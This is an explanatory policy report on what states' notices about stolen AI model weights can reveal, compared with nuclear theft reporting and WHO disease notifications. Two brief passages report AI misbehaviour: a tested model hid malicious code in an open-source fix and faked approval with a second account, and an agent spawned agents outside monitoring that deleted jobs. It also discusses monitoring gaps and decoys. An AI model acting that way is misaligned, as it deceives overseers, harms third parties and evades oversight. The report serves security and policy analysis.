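# Protecting sensitive security information in notices between states about stolen AI model weights

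## What a notice of stolen AI weights can give away

In a breach notice, a state tells other states, or an international body, that someone has stolen the weights of an AI model held in its territory. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The theft of a powerful model's weights therefore endangers countries that had no part in building it, so they have good reason to want a warning. But a detailed warning can give away sensitive information. Explaining how the thief got in helps other governments find the same weakness in their own systems, but it also helps other thieves. Explaining how the victim noticed the theft shows its rivals what it monitors. Governments have faced similar problems with missing nuclear material, disease outbreaks and software flaws, and have tried to address them with treaty clauses, labelling schemes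 and deliberate delays.

### Why a copy is enough, and why nobody can get it back

To train a model, a developer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, step by step until the model's outputs are good, then stores them in files. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into text. This does not require the training data, the researchers or the months of computing that went into the model. A thief does need suitable chips, many of them for the largest models, and software that loads the weights in the right arrangement. A state or a well-funded company could obtain both.

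Many of the protections around a commercial model are separate from its weights. A thief could run a stolen model without some of its safety mechanisms and without any oversight from the developer, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report. For example, the AI company Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary on the company's own report. Anthropic put Fable on general release with a wider set of classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests, and kept Mythos for invited organisations, but anyone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos's.

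The same commentary gives an example from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards off and with internet access. The institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten of those runs a model acted on its own against real targets online. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious one, it tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, and used a second account to fake approval for the change. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its report, so the details may change.

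Stolen weights cannot be recovered the way a stolen painting can, because the developer still has the originals and the thief may keep a copy. Even if the thief hands over a disk, or deletes files while an inspector watches, no inspection can prove that no other copy exists. When a model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can end unauthorised access through an API key, a credential for sending requests to the model, by cancelling the key. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at outside vendors had obtained an API key and used models without authorisation. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, and that nobody took any weights. A developer has no equivalent way to cut off use of a copied model, so governments would have to assume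 that the thief can go on using it for as long as it is useful.

### What other governments would do with a warning

A government that received a breach notice would first want to know whether its own developers, data centres and cloud companies had the flaw that let the thief in. It would look for signs that the stolen copy was in use, such as a hacking campaign whose methods resembled the model's or an unfamiliar online service whose answers matched the model's too closely. It would also prepare for misuse, by rushing software updates to hospitals and power companies if the model is good at hacking, or perhaps by talking to the firms that make DNA to order if it is good at biology.

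These jobs require different information. Checking for the flaw requires method detail, the part of a notice that describes how the thief took the weights. Looking for the copy requires the model's identity and a way to recognise its output. Preparing for misuse requires an honest description of what the model can do and hardly anything about the break-in. A country with no AI developers or large data centres would therefore get little from the method detail but a great deal from the description of capabilities.

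Governments already follow individual models by name. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to his country's critical infrastructure, though he did not claim that anyone had used either against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). A notice that did not name the stolen model would leave a minister like Chen guessing whether it was one of those two.

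| Part of the notice | Use to a receiving government | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fact of loss | Starting checks and alerts | The thief learns that the victim has noticed, and hides the copy |
| Which model, and what it can do | Preparing for the likely misuse | Buyers and other thieves learn what is worth pursuing |
| How complete the copy is | Judging whether the thief can run the model | The thief learns how much the victim knows |
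| Method detail | Finding and closing the same flaw | Other attackers repeat the theft elsewhere |
| Defence detail: how the state or company protects, monitors and investigates its systems | Judging how reliable the notice is; improving its own defences | Rival states and criminals plan around the defences |
| Company secrets, such as the model's design | Recognising the copy, in some cases | Competitors imitate the design |

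Stating in a notice how much of a model was copied can reveal faults in the victim's records. Developers limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights, which makes such large files slow to steal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft security standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), includes a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth, meant to stop weights leaving even when every other measure has failed. Under such limits, a developer could catch a theft partway through. A model with some of its layers missing will generally not work, so a partial theft calls for a very different response from a complete one. But if a thief who has the whole model reads that the victim believes only a third was taken, the thief learns that the victim's records are faulty.

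The thief can read much of the model's design from the stolen files, so leaving the design out of a notice protects the company's secrets only from others.

### Teaching the attack and exposing the defence

Misuse of a notice can do two kinds of harm, which general appeals to "security" tend to conflate. Details of the attack method can teach readers how to break into other developers' systems, often in other countries. That danger shrinks as those developers fix the flaw. Details of the defences reveal how the state or company that wrote the notice protects itself. That damage lasts until the victim changes its protections, which may take years, and software updates elsewhere don't reduce it. A single sentence can do both kinds of harm. If investigators write that the intruder avoided the alarm by copying files slowly over three weeks, they describe a technique and also reveal roughly how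 fast someone can copy files without triggering the alarm.

How the victim detected the theft is the most sensitive defensive detail. Anthropic, for example, has described plans for decoys, including fake model weights, that expose anyone who touches them. The plans appear in an October 2024 entry on the web page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (last updated in May 2026), which tracks the company's rules for matching safeguards to the danger of its models. Publishing the general idea does little harm, because an intruder still cannot tell which files are fake. A notice stating that a decoy had raised the alarm would do more harm, because the thief would learn that some of the stolen files were worthless and could compare files to work out how the fakes differ from the real weights.

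Explaining how an incident was discovered can also help an attacker by revealing gaps in the victim's monitoring. Anthropic's report describes an incident in which an AI agent on a sensitive computing cluster started further agents outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, so a reader can infer that the monitoring had missed the agents. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping permission checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of its sensitive clusters.

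The problem is harder for an intelligence service that learned of a theft by intercepting the thief's own communications. Even disclosing only that the weights were stolen can do damage, because the thief will ask how anyone could have known so soon. Leaving out details about how the service found out doesn't help, so it can only wait or find another, less sensitive source for the same fact.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* shows how one company decides which security details to publish. It lists ten controls that protect the weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must approve access. It notes that caveats on six of the ten are blacked out but does not identify which six, so outsiders cannot tell which controls are qualified. The public version also omits simple ways of disabling Anthropic's internal monitoring, to keep them out of search indexes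 and AI training data. Older secrecy rules did not have to account for the risk that a model trained on a published method could later explain it to anyone who asks. Yet the public version does give the rates at which Anthropic samples its internal traffic for review, which are as low as 0.02 per cent for some of it. That figure could help an intruder, but it also helps outsiders judge whether the monitoring is any good, and the company evidently decided that this mattered more.

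### How well developers can protect their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer can probably keep out. SL1 is enough against amateurs and SL2 against professional hackers looking for an easy target. SL3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders. SL4 is for ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking organisations, and SL5 is for their top-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Their task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

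On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI stood at or just below SL3. Reuters, whose account ran in The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Mehta in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, wrote that Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

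The objection is fair as far as the exact rating goes. Outside reviewers cannot see controls that a company keeps private, or know how well the published ones work. The objection matters much less to whether a state could steal the weights, because Anthropic itself concedes that one could. Its August report excludes sophisticated insiders, and state attackers armed with chains of previously unknown exploits, from the scope of its protections, and adds that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. An exploit is a working technique for using a flaw, or vulnerability, in a system.

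If the likeliest thief is a state, a notice sent to every member of a large international body may well reach it. Notifying only a few trusted governments still leaves the notice exposed if their computers are hacked. On the same day as the Financial Times report, the New York Times reported, citing US officials, that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaking into networks at several US agencies, including sensitive ones used by the CIA and FBI. Reuters could not verify that report either, and China has historically denied such allegations. Even so, a state that sends details of methods to an ally should allow for the chance that others will read them.

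### Weaknesses that developers share

Details of how a thief got in become both more dangerous and more useful to share as the number of systems with the same flaw grows. If the thief used a password that one employee had left in a public file, the details would be almost harmless, since the password no longer works, and almost useless to other developers, who have different passwords. But if the thief used a flaw in equipment that every large developer buys, a full description would show how to steal from all of them, and all of them would urgently need it.

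AI developers use much of the same equipment. Thiergart and colleagues note that in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the features that isolate the chip's memory and check its code depend on a protected area in the host computer's main processor. For SL5, the AI chip should control these features itself. Commercial chip makers also leave physical attacks out of their threat models. These gaps are public, and knowing about them is far from enough to steal a model. But if a thief turned one into a working exploit, a description of it could help attackers target any site with the same chips. A permanent fix could be slow, because hardware security features take years to develop. In the meantime, defenders who had the description could at least restrict physical access to the machines.

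Raising the general standard of security would reduce the problem. According to Mehta, however, Rosen's list of what the companies need includes cutting systems off from outside networks, stronger control over suppliers and tighter limits on what employees can see, all of which could slow the development of models. The shared weaknesses are therefore likely to remain for some time. A government with method detail about one of them has to ask whether a mitigation exists (a measure that closes the flaw or limits the harm) and how many recipients can apply it before the description leaks. Microsoft's programme for sharing vulnerabilities with security companies, discussed in a later section, provides evidence that such descriptions do reach attackers.

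### Whether any state has to send a notice

No treaty in force appears to require a state to tell other states that someone has stolen AI weights in its territory. The closest general treaty is probably the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, which many countries outside Europe have also joined. Article 26 allows but does not require a party to pass on information from its own investigations without a request. The sender may ask for confidentiality or set other conditions, and a recipient that accepts the information on those terms must keep to them.

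A lawyer might argue that customary international law requires states to warn others about stolen weights, citing the Corfu Channel case of 1949. The International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned shipping about a minefield in its waters, after mines had damaged two British warships and killed sailors. A state that knows stolen weights endanger others and says nothing is in a similar position. But the analogy is strained, because stolen weights may be anywhere, while the mines lay in Albanian waters, and because the state that would have to give the warning is itself the victim of the theft.

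Systems for sharing this kind of information are undeveloped even within countries. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needed. Better sharing of information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance, after a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets. *AI Security Priorities* describes this as building dedicated, trusted systems between AI companies, the rest of industry and government. It also calls for governments to give companies classified intelligence about threats. If that happens, a company's account of how it caught a thief may contain an intelligence service's secrets, and the service will want a say in what goes into the notice.

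## Nuclear theft reports: Article 6 of the physical protection convention and the IAEA database

States have a treaty duty to warn other states about stolen nuclear material, but not about stolen AI model weights. Article 5 of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM), in force since 1987, imposes this duty. Article 6 sets out what a state may leave out of the warning and how recipients must handle the information. Many states also report thefts and losses to a confidential database at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects the peaceful use of nuclear technology.

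### The duty that Article 6 limits

Under Article 5(2)(a), a state party must take "appropriate steps" to inform other states as soon as possible of any theft of nuclear material, or of a credible threat of one. It only has to tell the states that "appear to it to be concerned", so it chooses the recipients, and it informs international organisations "where appropriate". Under Article 5(2)(b), the states concerned must exchange information, "as appropriate", to recover the material or protect material under threat. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a collection of treaty texts from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) in California, contains both the original convention and its 2005 amendment.

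The original convention set protection standards only for material in international transport. Its duty to inform and its confidentiality clause also covered material in domestic use and storage, provided it was for peaceful purposes. A state that lost plutonium from a weapons programme would not have to notify anyone under this treaty.

### What the recipient promises

Article 6(1) obliges parties to take "appropriate measures consistent with their national law" to keep confidential any information they receive "in confidence" under the convention, either from another party or through an activity that implements the convention.

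Article 6's confidentiality clause protects less than it may seem to. The convention does not define "in confidence", so a sender that neither marks its notice as confidential nor agrees on its status beforehand may have no claim to protection. The clause does not cover a tip that one intelligence service gives another outside the convention. The recipient also promises only to take protective measures, not to guarantee secrecy. If it vets its staff and locks the notice in a safe, and a spy photographs it anyway, it has probably kept its word. A country that had to release the notice under its freedom of information law could likewise argue that it did everything its own law allowed.

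A second sentence provides that when states give information to international organisations in confidence, "steps shall be taken" to ensure its protection. The drafters did not specify who must take those steps. The IAEA is not a party to the convention, so the sentence cannot easily bind it directly. The sentence probably means that states, as senders and as members, must ensure that the organisation has adequate rules. Either way, a sender has to check those rules to learn how well its information will be protected.

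### What the sender may leave out

Article 6(2) lets a party withhold information if its national law does not permit disclosure, or if disclosure would jeopardise its own security or "the physical protection of nuclear material". Physical protection means the guards, barriers, alarms and procedures used to prevent theft or sabotage of the material.

The national law ground lets a state withhold information whenever its law forbids disclosure, whether or not disclosure would do harm, and each state writes its own laws. Under the general law of treaties, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach, but the convention lets domestic law limit what a state must disclose.

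The security ground covers intelligence sources and much of what this report calls defence detail. The physical protection ground is not limited to one state's material, so a state could withhold a technique because it would work on a storehouse in another country. The clause therefore covers method detail too, even when the state that suffered the theft has already repaired its own weakness.

### Whether the exception empties the duty

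A government that did not want to report nuclear thefts could pass a law making every such theft a state secret. National law would then forbid the notice, Article 6(2) would excuse the government from giving it, and Article 5(2)(a) would not bind any government that wanted to stay silent. The wording of Article 5 supports this argument, since it calls for cooperation "in accordance with" national law.

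The wording of the exception supports a narrower reading. It covers "any information which" meets one of the grounds, so a state has to apply it to each fact separately. Grounds for withholding details of an alarm system do not justify withholding the fact that material was lost. States must also carry out their treaties in good faith. A secrecy law that removed the duty to inform entirely would be hard to reconcile with good faith, though other governments might struggle to prove why a parliament had passed it.

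Suppose a thief takes two kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a fuel plant after bribing a guard and learning when the cameras stop recording. The state can tell its neighbours what is missing, its quantity and chemical form, how the container is marked and when it probably left the plant. It can omit the bribe and the gap in the recordings, which a customs officer searching lorries would hardly need to know about. In a case like this, the state can withhold details under paragraph 2 and still give a useful warning.

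Suppose instead that the police heard of the theft from an informer inside the smuggling gang and expect to arrest the buyers next week. If even the fact of the theft leaked, the informer could be killed. Paragraph 2 could plausibly justify complete silence until the arrests. After the arrests, that reason would be gone and the duty to inform should apply again, but Article 6 has no provision that says so.

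So the exception does not make the duty meaningless in general, though it can in particular cases. The more serious weakness is that other governments may never learn that a state has used the exception, because Article 6 does not require a state to mark its omissions or even mention that it has made any.

### Who judges

The convention does not specify who decides whether disclosure "would jeopardize" security. *The International Legal Framework against CBRN Terrorism* (2023), a training module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, describes the same exemption in a later treaty and does not specify who decides either. In practice, the state that holds the information decides first, because nobody else knows what it contains.

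It is less clear whether a court could overrule that state, but the wording suggests that it could. The drafters said so explicitly when they wanted a state's own opinion to be decisive, as in Article 5, which refers to states that "appear to it" to be concerned. Article 6(2) has no such wording. Its test is whether disclosure would cause harm, which a court can at least try to determine.

No international court appears to have ruled on Article 6. The nearest case is probably *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)*, decided by the International Court of Justice in 2008. Djibouti asked for France's file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge found dead there in 1995, and France refused. Their treaty allowed a state to refuse if it considered that helping would probably harm its security or other essential interests. According to a case summary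 by IHRDA, an African human rights institute, the court accepted that France's reasons fell within this exception. It also declined to order France to hand over the file with some pages removed. But it held that France had broken the treaty by not giving Djibouti its reasons.

The court treated the French decision as reviewable. *Declaration of Judge Keith* agreed that the court could examine the reasons, but called that power very limited and noted that the court had relied on the principle of good faith. Briese (2009), writing about clauses that let a state judge for itself whether an exception applies, looked for a more general standard in how domestic courts review officials' decisions.

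Since Article 6(2) does not refer to what the state "considers", a court should have at least as much room to review a refusal under the CPPNM as under the treaty between France and Djibouti. It would probably still defer heavily, because judges are poorly placed to assess a claim about alarm systems. Unlike that treaty, the CPPNM does not require a state to give reasons for a refusal.

### What a state can do about a leak

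If a recipient leaks a notice, Article 17 requires the two states to consult. If that fails, either can go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out of those procedures when it joined. Article 6 sets no penalty for a leak and does not require the recipient to tell the sender about it.

Under the general law of state responsibility, a state that broke its promise to protect the information would have to stop the breach and repair the damage, but neither would make the information secret again. The sender would also have to prove which recipient was at fault and that the recipient's safeguards had been inadequate, which could be very difficult if ten governments had the notice. The sender's most effective response is probably to tell the suspected state less next time, which would penalize the leak but also make later warnings less informative.

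People who leak sensitive information face whatever penalties their own country's law provides. The IAEA's *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), a non-binding draft guide for governments, recommends legislation with specific penalties for breaches of confidentiality, such as fines, criminal sentences or suspension of an operator's authorisation. It also recommends requiring organisations to report information security incidents to the national authorities, with further penalties if they fail to do so.

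### What changed in 2005

States adopted an amendment to the CPPNM in July 2005, and it took effect in May 2016 for those that had joined it. Most of it concerns the protection of nuclear facilities, but it also changed Article 6 in three ways. The new text protects information that states give in confidence to countries outside the convention. It lets a state withhold information that would endanger either nuclear facilities or nuclear material. A party that receives information in confidence from another party may now pass it to third parties only with the consent of the party that provided it.

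This consent rule gives the originator control over where its information goes. Under the 1980 text, a recipient could argue that sharing a notice with an ally did not breach confidentiality, as long as the ally kept it confidential too. The amended text rules out that argument. But the rule covers only what one party receives from another, and does not mention information that an international organisation holds. It also has no exception for emergencies, so a government that realises a third country is in danger must still ask for consent before sharing the details.

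The amendment also introduced twelve "fundamental principles" of physical protection, which states must apply "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Under Principle L, on confidentiality, each state should set requirements for protecting information whose unauthorised disclosure "could" compromise physical protection. The principle concerns domestic secrecy, and states that follow it will usually do so through laws and regulations. Those rules then count as national law under Article 6(2). Apart from national law, the test in Article 6(2) is whether disclosure "would" jeopardise physical protection. The looser "could" test can therefore determine, through national law, what goes into a notice.

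### The nuclear terrorism convention

Article 7(2) and (3) of the 2005 International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism reuse the wording of the original CPPNM almost unchanged. They contain no rule about consent to onward sharing and do not mention the protection of facilities, although states adopted this treaty only three months before the CPPNM amendment.

States have a duty to inform others "without delay" about offences and preparations for them, and the information they exchange should be "accurate and verified". These aims conflict in the first days after a theft, when little is certain, and a reluctant government could always claim that it was still checking. The recipients are the states that might have jurisdiction to prosecute, such as the suspect's home country. This suits a criminal investigation, but it could leave out a neighbour that is in danger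 without having jurisdiction. The offences mostly require a purpose such as killing people, doing serious damage or coercing a government, so a theft committed only to sell the material might not trigger the duty.

The treaty does improve on the CPPNM in one practical respect, by requiring contact points that other states can reach at any hour. Its dispute settlement system has the same gap. The Dutch government's Treaty Database records a 2011 declaration by Algeria that such disputes should go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice only if every party agrees.

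### How the IAEA database divides a report

The IAEA set up its Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) in 1995, after the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling. It covers thefts, losses, illegal sales, scams and radioactive objects found in scrap yards. Participation is voluntary, and states that join do not have to report anything. Reporting to the database does not fulfil a state's duties under the CPPNM.

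A year after the launch, the IAEA divided the reporting form in two so that states could restrict part of what they sent. The IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023) describes both parts. Part 1 gives the date and place of the incident, its type, the material involved and whether anyone has recovered it. Part 2 summarises what happened and, if the state is willing, adds details such as the kind of people responsible, their intentions and the progress of the police investigation. The form should not contain personal information about suspects.

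| Reader | What the reader can see |
|---|---|
| Participating states | Part 1; Part 2 unless the reporting state has restricted it; quarterly bulletins and a detailed analysis every two years |
| The IAEA's safeguards department and emergency centre | Part 1; Part 2 unless the reporting state has restricted it |
| Participating international organisations | Part 1 only, along with quarterly bulletins and searchable statistics |
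| States outside the programme | Nothing from the database, although they may report to it |
| The public | Yearly totals and other general statistics |

International organisations never see Part 2, even if the reporting state would allow it. Interpol and the World Customs Organization are among those with limited access, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. They have a separate page on the IAEA's portal that shows only Part 1, and they do not receive the two-yearly analysis because it draws on Part 2. A police officer at Interpol can therefore learn that a caesium source disappeared from a hospital in a certain city, and search for it, without reading how the thief entered the building.

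A restriction on Part 2 lasts until the reporting state lifts it. Until then, the IAEA also leaves the restricted information out of its analysis, so other governments cannot see it and the trends they read about do not reflect it. The guidelines suggest sending the minimum first and updating the report later, for instance when a court case no longer prevents it. They set no date or event that would force a state to release the rest.

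Each country's national contact point may let up to five people log in, so the 145 participating states could have as many as 725 government users. Some of these states are bitter rivals. Users can pass information to colleagues, but the guidelines limit this to officials who need it for their work in nuclear security. Canada sends reports of incidents with a possible link to trafficking to one group, mostly police, intelligence and border officers, and reports of every kind of incident to a smaller group. A suggested model also lets hospitals, metal recyclers and other companies receive reports of some incidents, case by case, so that they can watch for similar ones. A state should not publish another state's data without that state's consent.

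The database's computer security is decent but not exceptional. Users need a password and a second code, which can arrive by email, and administrators apply software updates, use firewalls and scan for weaknesses. The IAEA treats the database as "Restricted Information", a category for material whose disclosure could harm the agency's interests or embarrass it. Documents that a state has marked as confidential are stored elsewhere. A government with secret information would therefore have good reason to restrict Part 2 or leave the information off the form.

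The database programme's terms of reference encourage states to report within 24 hours, but the IAEA says they rarely do. The IAEA did not design the database as an alert system, and it runs a separate website for emergencies.

### What the reporting figures can show

States reported 4,626 incidents to the IAEA from 1993 to the end of 2025, including 730 thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents, up from 147 in 2024. The IAEA attributes the rise to states reporting older cases.

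The running totals fit that explanation. VOA, the US broadcaster, gave a total of 4,243 for the end of 2023, and Nuclear Engineering International reported 4,390 a year later. The differences between successive totals are exactly 147 and 236, so each yearly figure seems to be the number of reports received that year, regardless of when the incidents took place. A jump in the figures need not mean that more material went missing. The rise in 2006 and 2007, for example, came from a change in how a single state reported.

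Some of the 111 states that reported nothing in 2025 surely had nothing to report, since many countries possess little radioactive material, and others may have failed to notice a loss. Not reporting therefore does not by itself show that a state was unwilling. The number of reporting states has changed little in years. It was 36 in 2019, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*, and 31 in 2023. Over roughly the same period, membership grew from the 138 states that the IAEA (2019) listed at the end of 2018 to 145, so joining evidently takes little effort and commits a government to little.

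Most of the incidents are minor. The IAEA classes 3,147 of them, about two thirds, as unlikely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use, and only 359 as likely to be. Many thieves wanted the device for its resale or scrap value and may not have known that it was radioactive. A report of such a theft contains little about method that is worth hiding. Much of the information may also be public already. CNS's *Nuclear Trafficking 2020* (2020), which draws on its own open database, counted 167 new incidents in 2019, close to the 189 that states reported to the IAEA for that year. The two lists may differ in what they include, so the similar totals only suggest that they overlap.

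Confidentiality may well have encouraged states to report, but these figures cannot prove it. The database has used a two-part form almost from the start, so there is no long earlier period to compare. The public statistics also omit how often states restrict Part 2, which would be the most useful number. The record shows only that governments that disagree about a great deal have used the form for three decades, at least for losses that do not embarrass them much. A state that had lost bomb-grade uranium would face a very different decision.

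### Which facts about a facility are sensitive

Neither Article 6 nor the database guidelines list the facts that would endanger physical protection, but the IAEA's draft guide on sensitive information gives examples. These include descriptions of a site's security arrangements, assessments of the threats the site should withstand, the location and transport of material, the names of staff with access to the material, and an airport's weak points in detecting smuggled material.

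In the guide's example, a thief who obtained a site's security plan could learn where the barriers are, whether the guards are armed, how large the response force is and how long it takes to arrive. None of this belongs in a theft notice, and leaving it out would not make the missing material harder to find. The location of the theft is a more difficult case, because Part 1 asks for it and the guide lists the location of nuclear material as sensitive. Disclosing it usually does little harm once the material is gone, but it could matter if the site still holds more, or if the material was stolen on the road and the location reveals a route that other shipments use.

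Facts that are harmless on their own can also be revealing together. The draft warns that a reader may infer the context of a piece of information from enough other pieces. If a notice gives the hours when the material left and when staff raised the alarm, a reader can work out how long the site took to detect the loss. A state therefore has to check the whole notice as well as each fact in it.

The list also includes a weakness in an unimportant system that would point to the same weakness in an important one. For example, disclosing a fault in the lock on a nuclear plant's storeroom could help a thief who knows that the vault has the same lock. The guide also recognises that secrecy can keep people from getting information in time to do their jobs. Where that would have worse consequences than disclosure, the guide puts availability before confidentiality.

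### From missing uranium to copied weights

A state can describe missing uranium precisely without describing the security around it. Dividing the form has little drawback because the facts that help a customs officer recognise a container are different from those that would help someone steal another one. Much of a breach notice would divide in the same way. Part 1 could cover the stolen model's name, its capabilities and the completeness of the copy, with details of the method and the defences in a Part 2 that the originator could restrict.

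The division works less well when many AI laboratories share a flaw, because the restricted Part 2 then contains what the other laboratories most need to know. Nuclear sites can have the same problem, since they buy locks and sensors from the same suppliers. But a software flaw can spread much further, and an attacker may be able to exploit it from another continent.

Article 6(2) handles this case badly because it lets a state withhold information when disclosure would endanger others, but does not address the danger of leaving them uninformed. The amended rule on consent could make matters worse. Suppose state A tells state B about the flaw in confidence, and only a manufacturer in state C can repair it. If the amended Article 6 applied, B could not tell the manufacturer or C's government until A agreed, and the flaw would remain in all three countries in the meantime. A could avoid this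 by consenting, in the notice itself, to B sharing the information with the manufacturer and anyone else who has to make the repair.

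## Disease notifications: Article 11 of the International Health Regulations

Under the amended nuclear convention, a government that receives a confidential warning must get the sender's consent before passing it on, however urgent the danger to others. Under the *International Health Regulations (2005)*, or IHR, by contrast, a state reports a disease outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, which at first keeps the report confidential. Once the outbreak meets one of four conditions, WHO can share the report with all other governments, even if the reporting state objects.

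WHO's member states adopted the current IHR in 2005, two years after the SARS epidemic, and amended them in 2024. The regulations had 197 parties by the end of 2025, so nearly every government has accepted some version of this arrangement.

### What a state has to report

A state must notify WHO of any event in its territory that may be a "public health emergency of international concern". This means an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a joint response. Officials normally decide by answering four questions, including whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread abroad. If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It must then keep sending details, including laboratory results, case and death counts, and the measures it has taken.

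If officials know too little to answer the questions, Article 8 encourages them to consult WHO anyway. Under Article 9(2), a state that learns of a danger outside its territory from infected travellers, disease-carrying animals or contaminated goods should tell WHO within 24 hours, "as far as practicable".

Under Article 9(1), WHO can also use unofficial reports, for instance from doctors or newspapers. Before acting on one, WHO must ask the government concerned to verify it, and the government has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply. WHO makes the information available to other states. It may keep the source confidential "only where it is duly justified", so a doctor who reports an outbreak that the government is hiding cannot count on anonymity.

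### When WHO may tell other governments

Article 11(1) requires WHO to send all states, "in confidence" and as soon as possible, the public health information they need in order to respond to a risk. Article 11(2) restricts this duty for information that WHO received from a state's notification, a consultation or a report about a danger abroad. WHO may use such information to check and assess the event and to offer help. Unless the states concerned agree, it may not make the information "generally available" to other states until one of four release triggers applies:

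- WHO's Director-General has declared a public health emergency of international concern.
- WHO has confirmed evidence that the infection or contamination has spread internationally.
- There is evidence that measures to stop international spread will probably fail because of the nature of the disease or its carrier, or that the state cannot carry them out.
- The movement of travellers or goods that may be affected calls for immediate international controls.

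If a country notifies WHO of twelve cases of a new pneumonia, all linked to one farm, and the country's hospitals are coping, probably none of these triggers applies. WHO can send experts and help test samples, but it needs the country's agreement to circulate the notice. If a traveller from the area then falls ill in a neighbouring country and WHO confirms the link, WHO no longer needs that agreement.

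Article 11(3) still requires WHO to consult the affected state about any plan to release information. The state can use the consultation to argue for delay, and the paragraph sets no time limit, but it does not give the state a veto. PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* reported that WHO cannot publish information about an outbreak without the country's approval. That is roughly right for a notified outbreak before a trigger applies, but too broad as a description of WHO's powers.

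WHO mostly decides whether a trigger has been met. The Director-General declares an emergency after consulting the affected state and hearing an expert committee, and can do so over the state's objection. WHO also confirms international spread. The IHR do not specify who judges the other two triggers, but WHO holds the information and would have to decide whether to send it. Under Article 6(2) of the nuclear convention, by contrast, the state that suffered the theft makes the first decision about what others may know.

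Unofficial reports under Article 9(1) are not on the list of information that WHO must withhold. On a plain reading, WHO is therefore freer to circulate a doctor's account of an outbreak than a government's notice of the same outbreak. This gives governments a reason to report before somebody else does.

A state can also lose control of the information by refusing WHO's help. WHO must offer to work with the affected state on assessing a possible emergency. If the state does not accept and the risk is large enough, under Article 10(4) WHO "should" share the information it has with other states, taking the affected state's views into account.

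The rules for telling the public are stricter. Article 11(4) lets WHO publish notified information that it has already released to states, but only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative, independent account. WHO can therefore use this provision to correct a rumour, but not to announce an outbreak that is not yet public. It announces emergency declarations under a separate article.

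Article 11(1) also provides that WHO "should" pass on information that might help other states prevent "similar incidents". If a laboratory accident caused an outbreak, for example, other countries might want to know which piece of equipment failed. This provision does not specify whether WHO must wait for a release trigger, so WHO could read it either way.

### What changed in 2024

The amendments made only one change to Article 11, adding the phrase "including a pandemic emergency" to the trigger about declared emergencies. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) marks every change. A pandemic emergency is a new, higher level of alert, but by definition it is also a public health emergency of international concern, so the added phrase does not let WHO release anything that the old text would have kept confidential.

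The change to Article 10(4) probably matters more. The amendments replaced "may" with "should", so WHO now "should" share information with other states when a state refuses help. They made the same change in Article 8, so states now "should" consult WHO about uncertain events.

The 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most states. The date was a year later for four states that had rejected an earlier change to the timetable. By November 2025, eleven states, including the United States, Germany, Canada and Brazil, had rejected the amendments. Several of these states, such as Germany, only needed more time for parliamentary approval.

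Some governments had proposed going much further. WHO's *Reference document* sets their proposals beside comments from an expert review committee. One proposal would have made sharing the default and added a fifth trigger, allowing WHO to release information whenever it judged that other states needed it to assess their own risks. WHO would have had to inform the affected state but no longer consult it. States adopted none of these changes, although the committee found the proposals for Article 11 generally in line with the article's aim.

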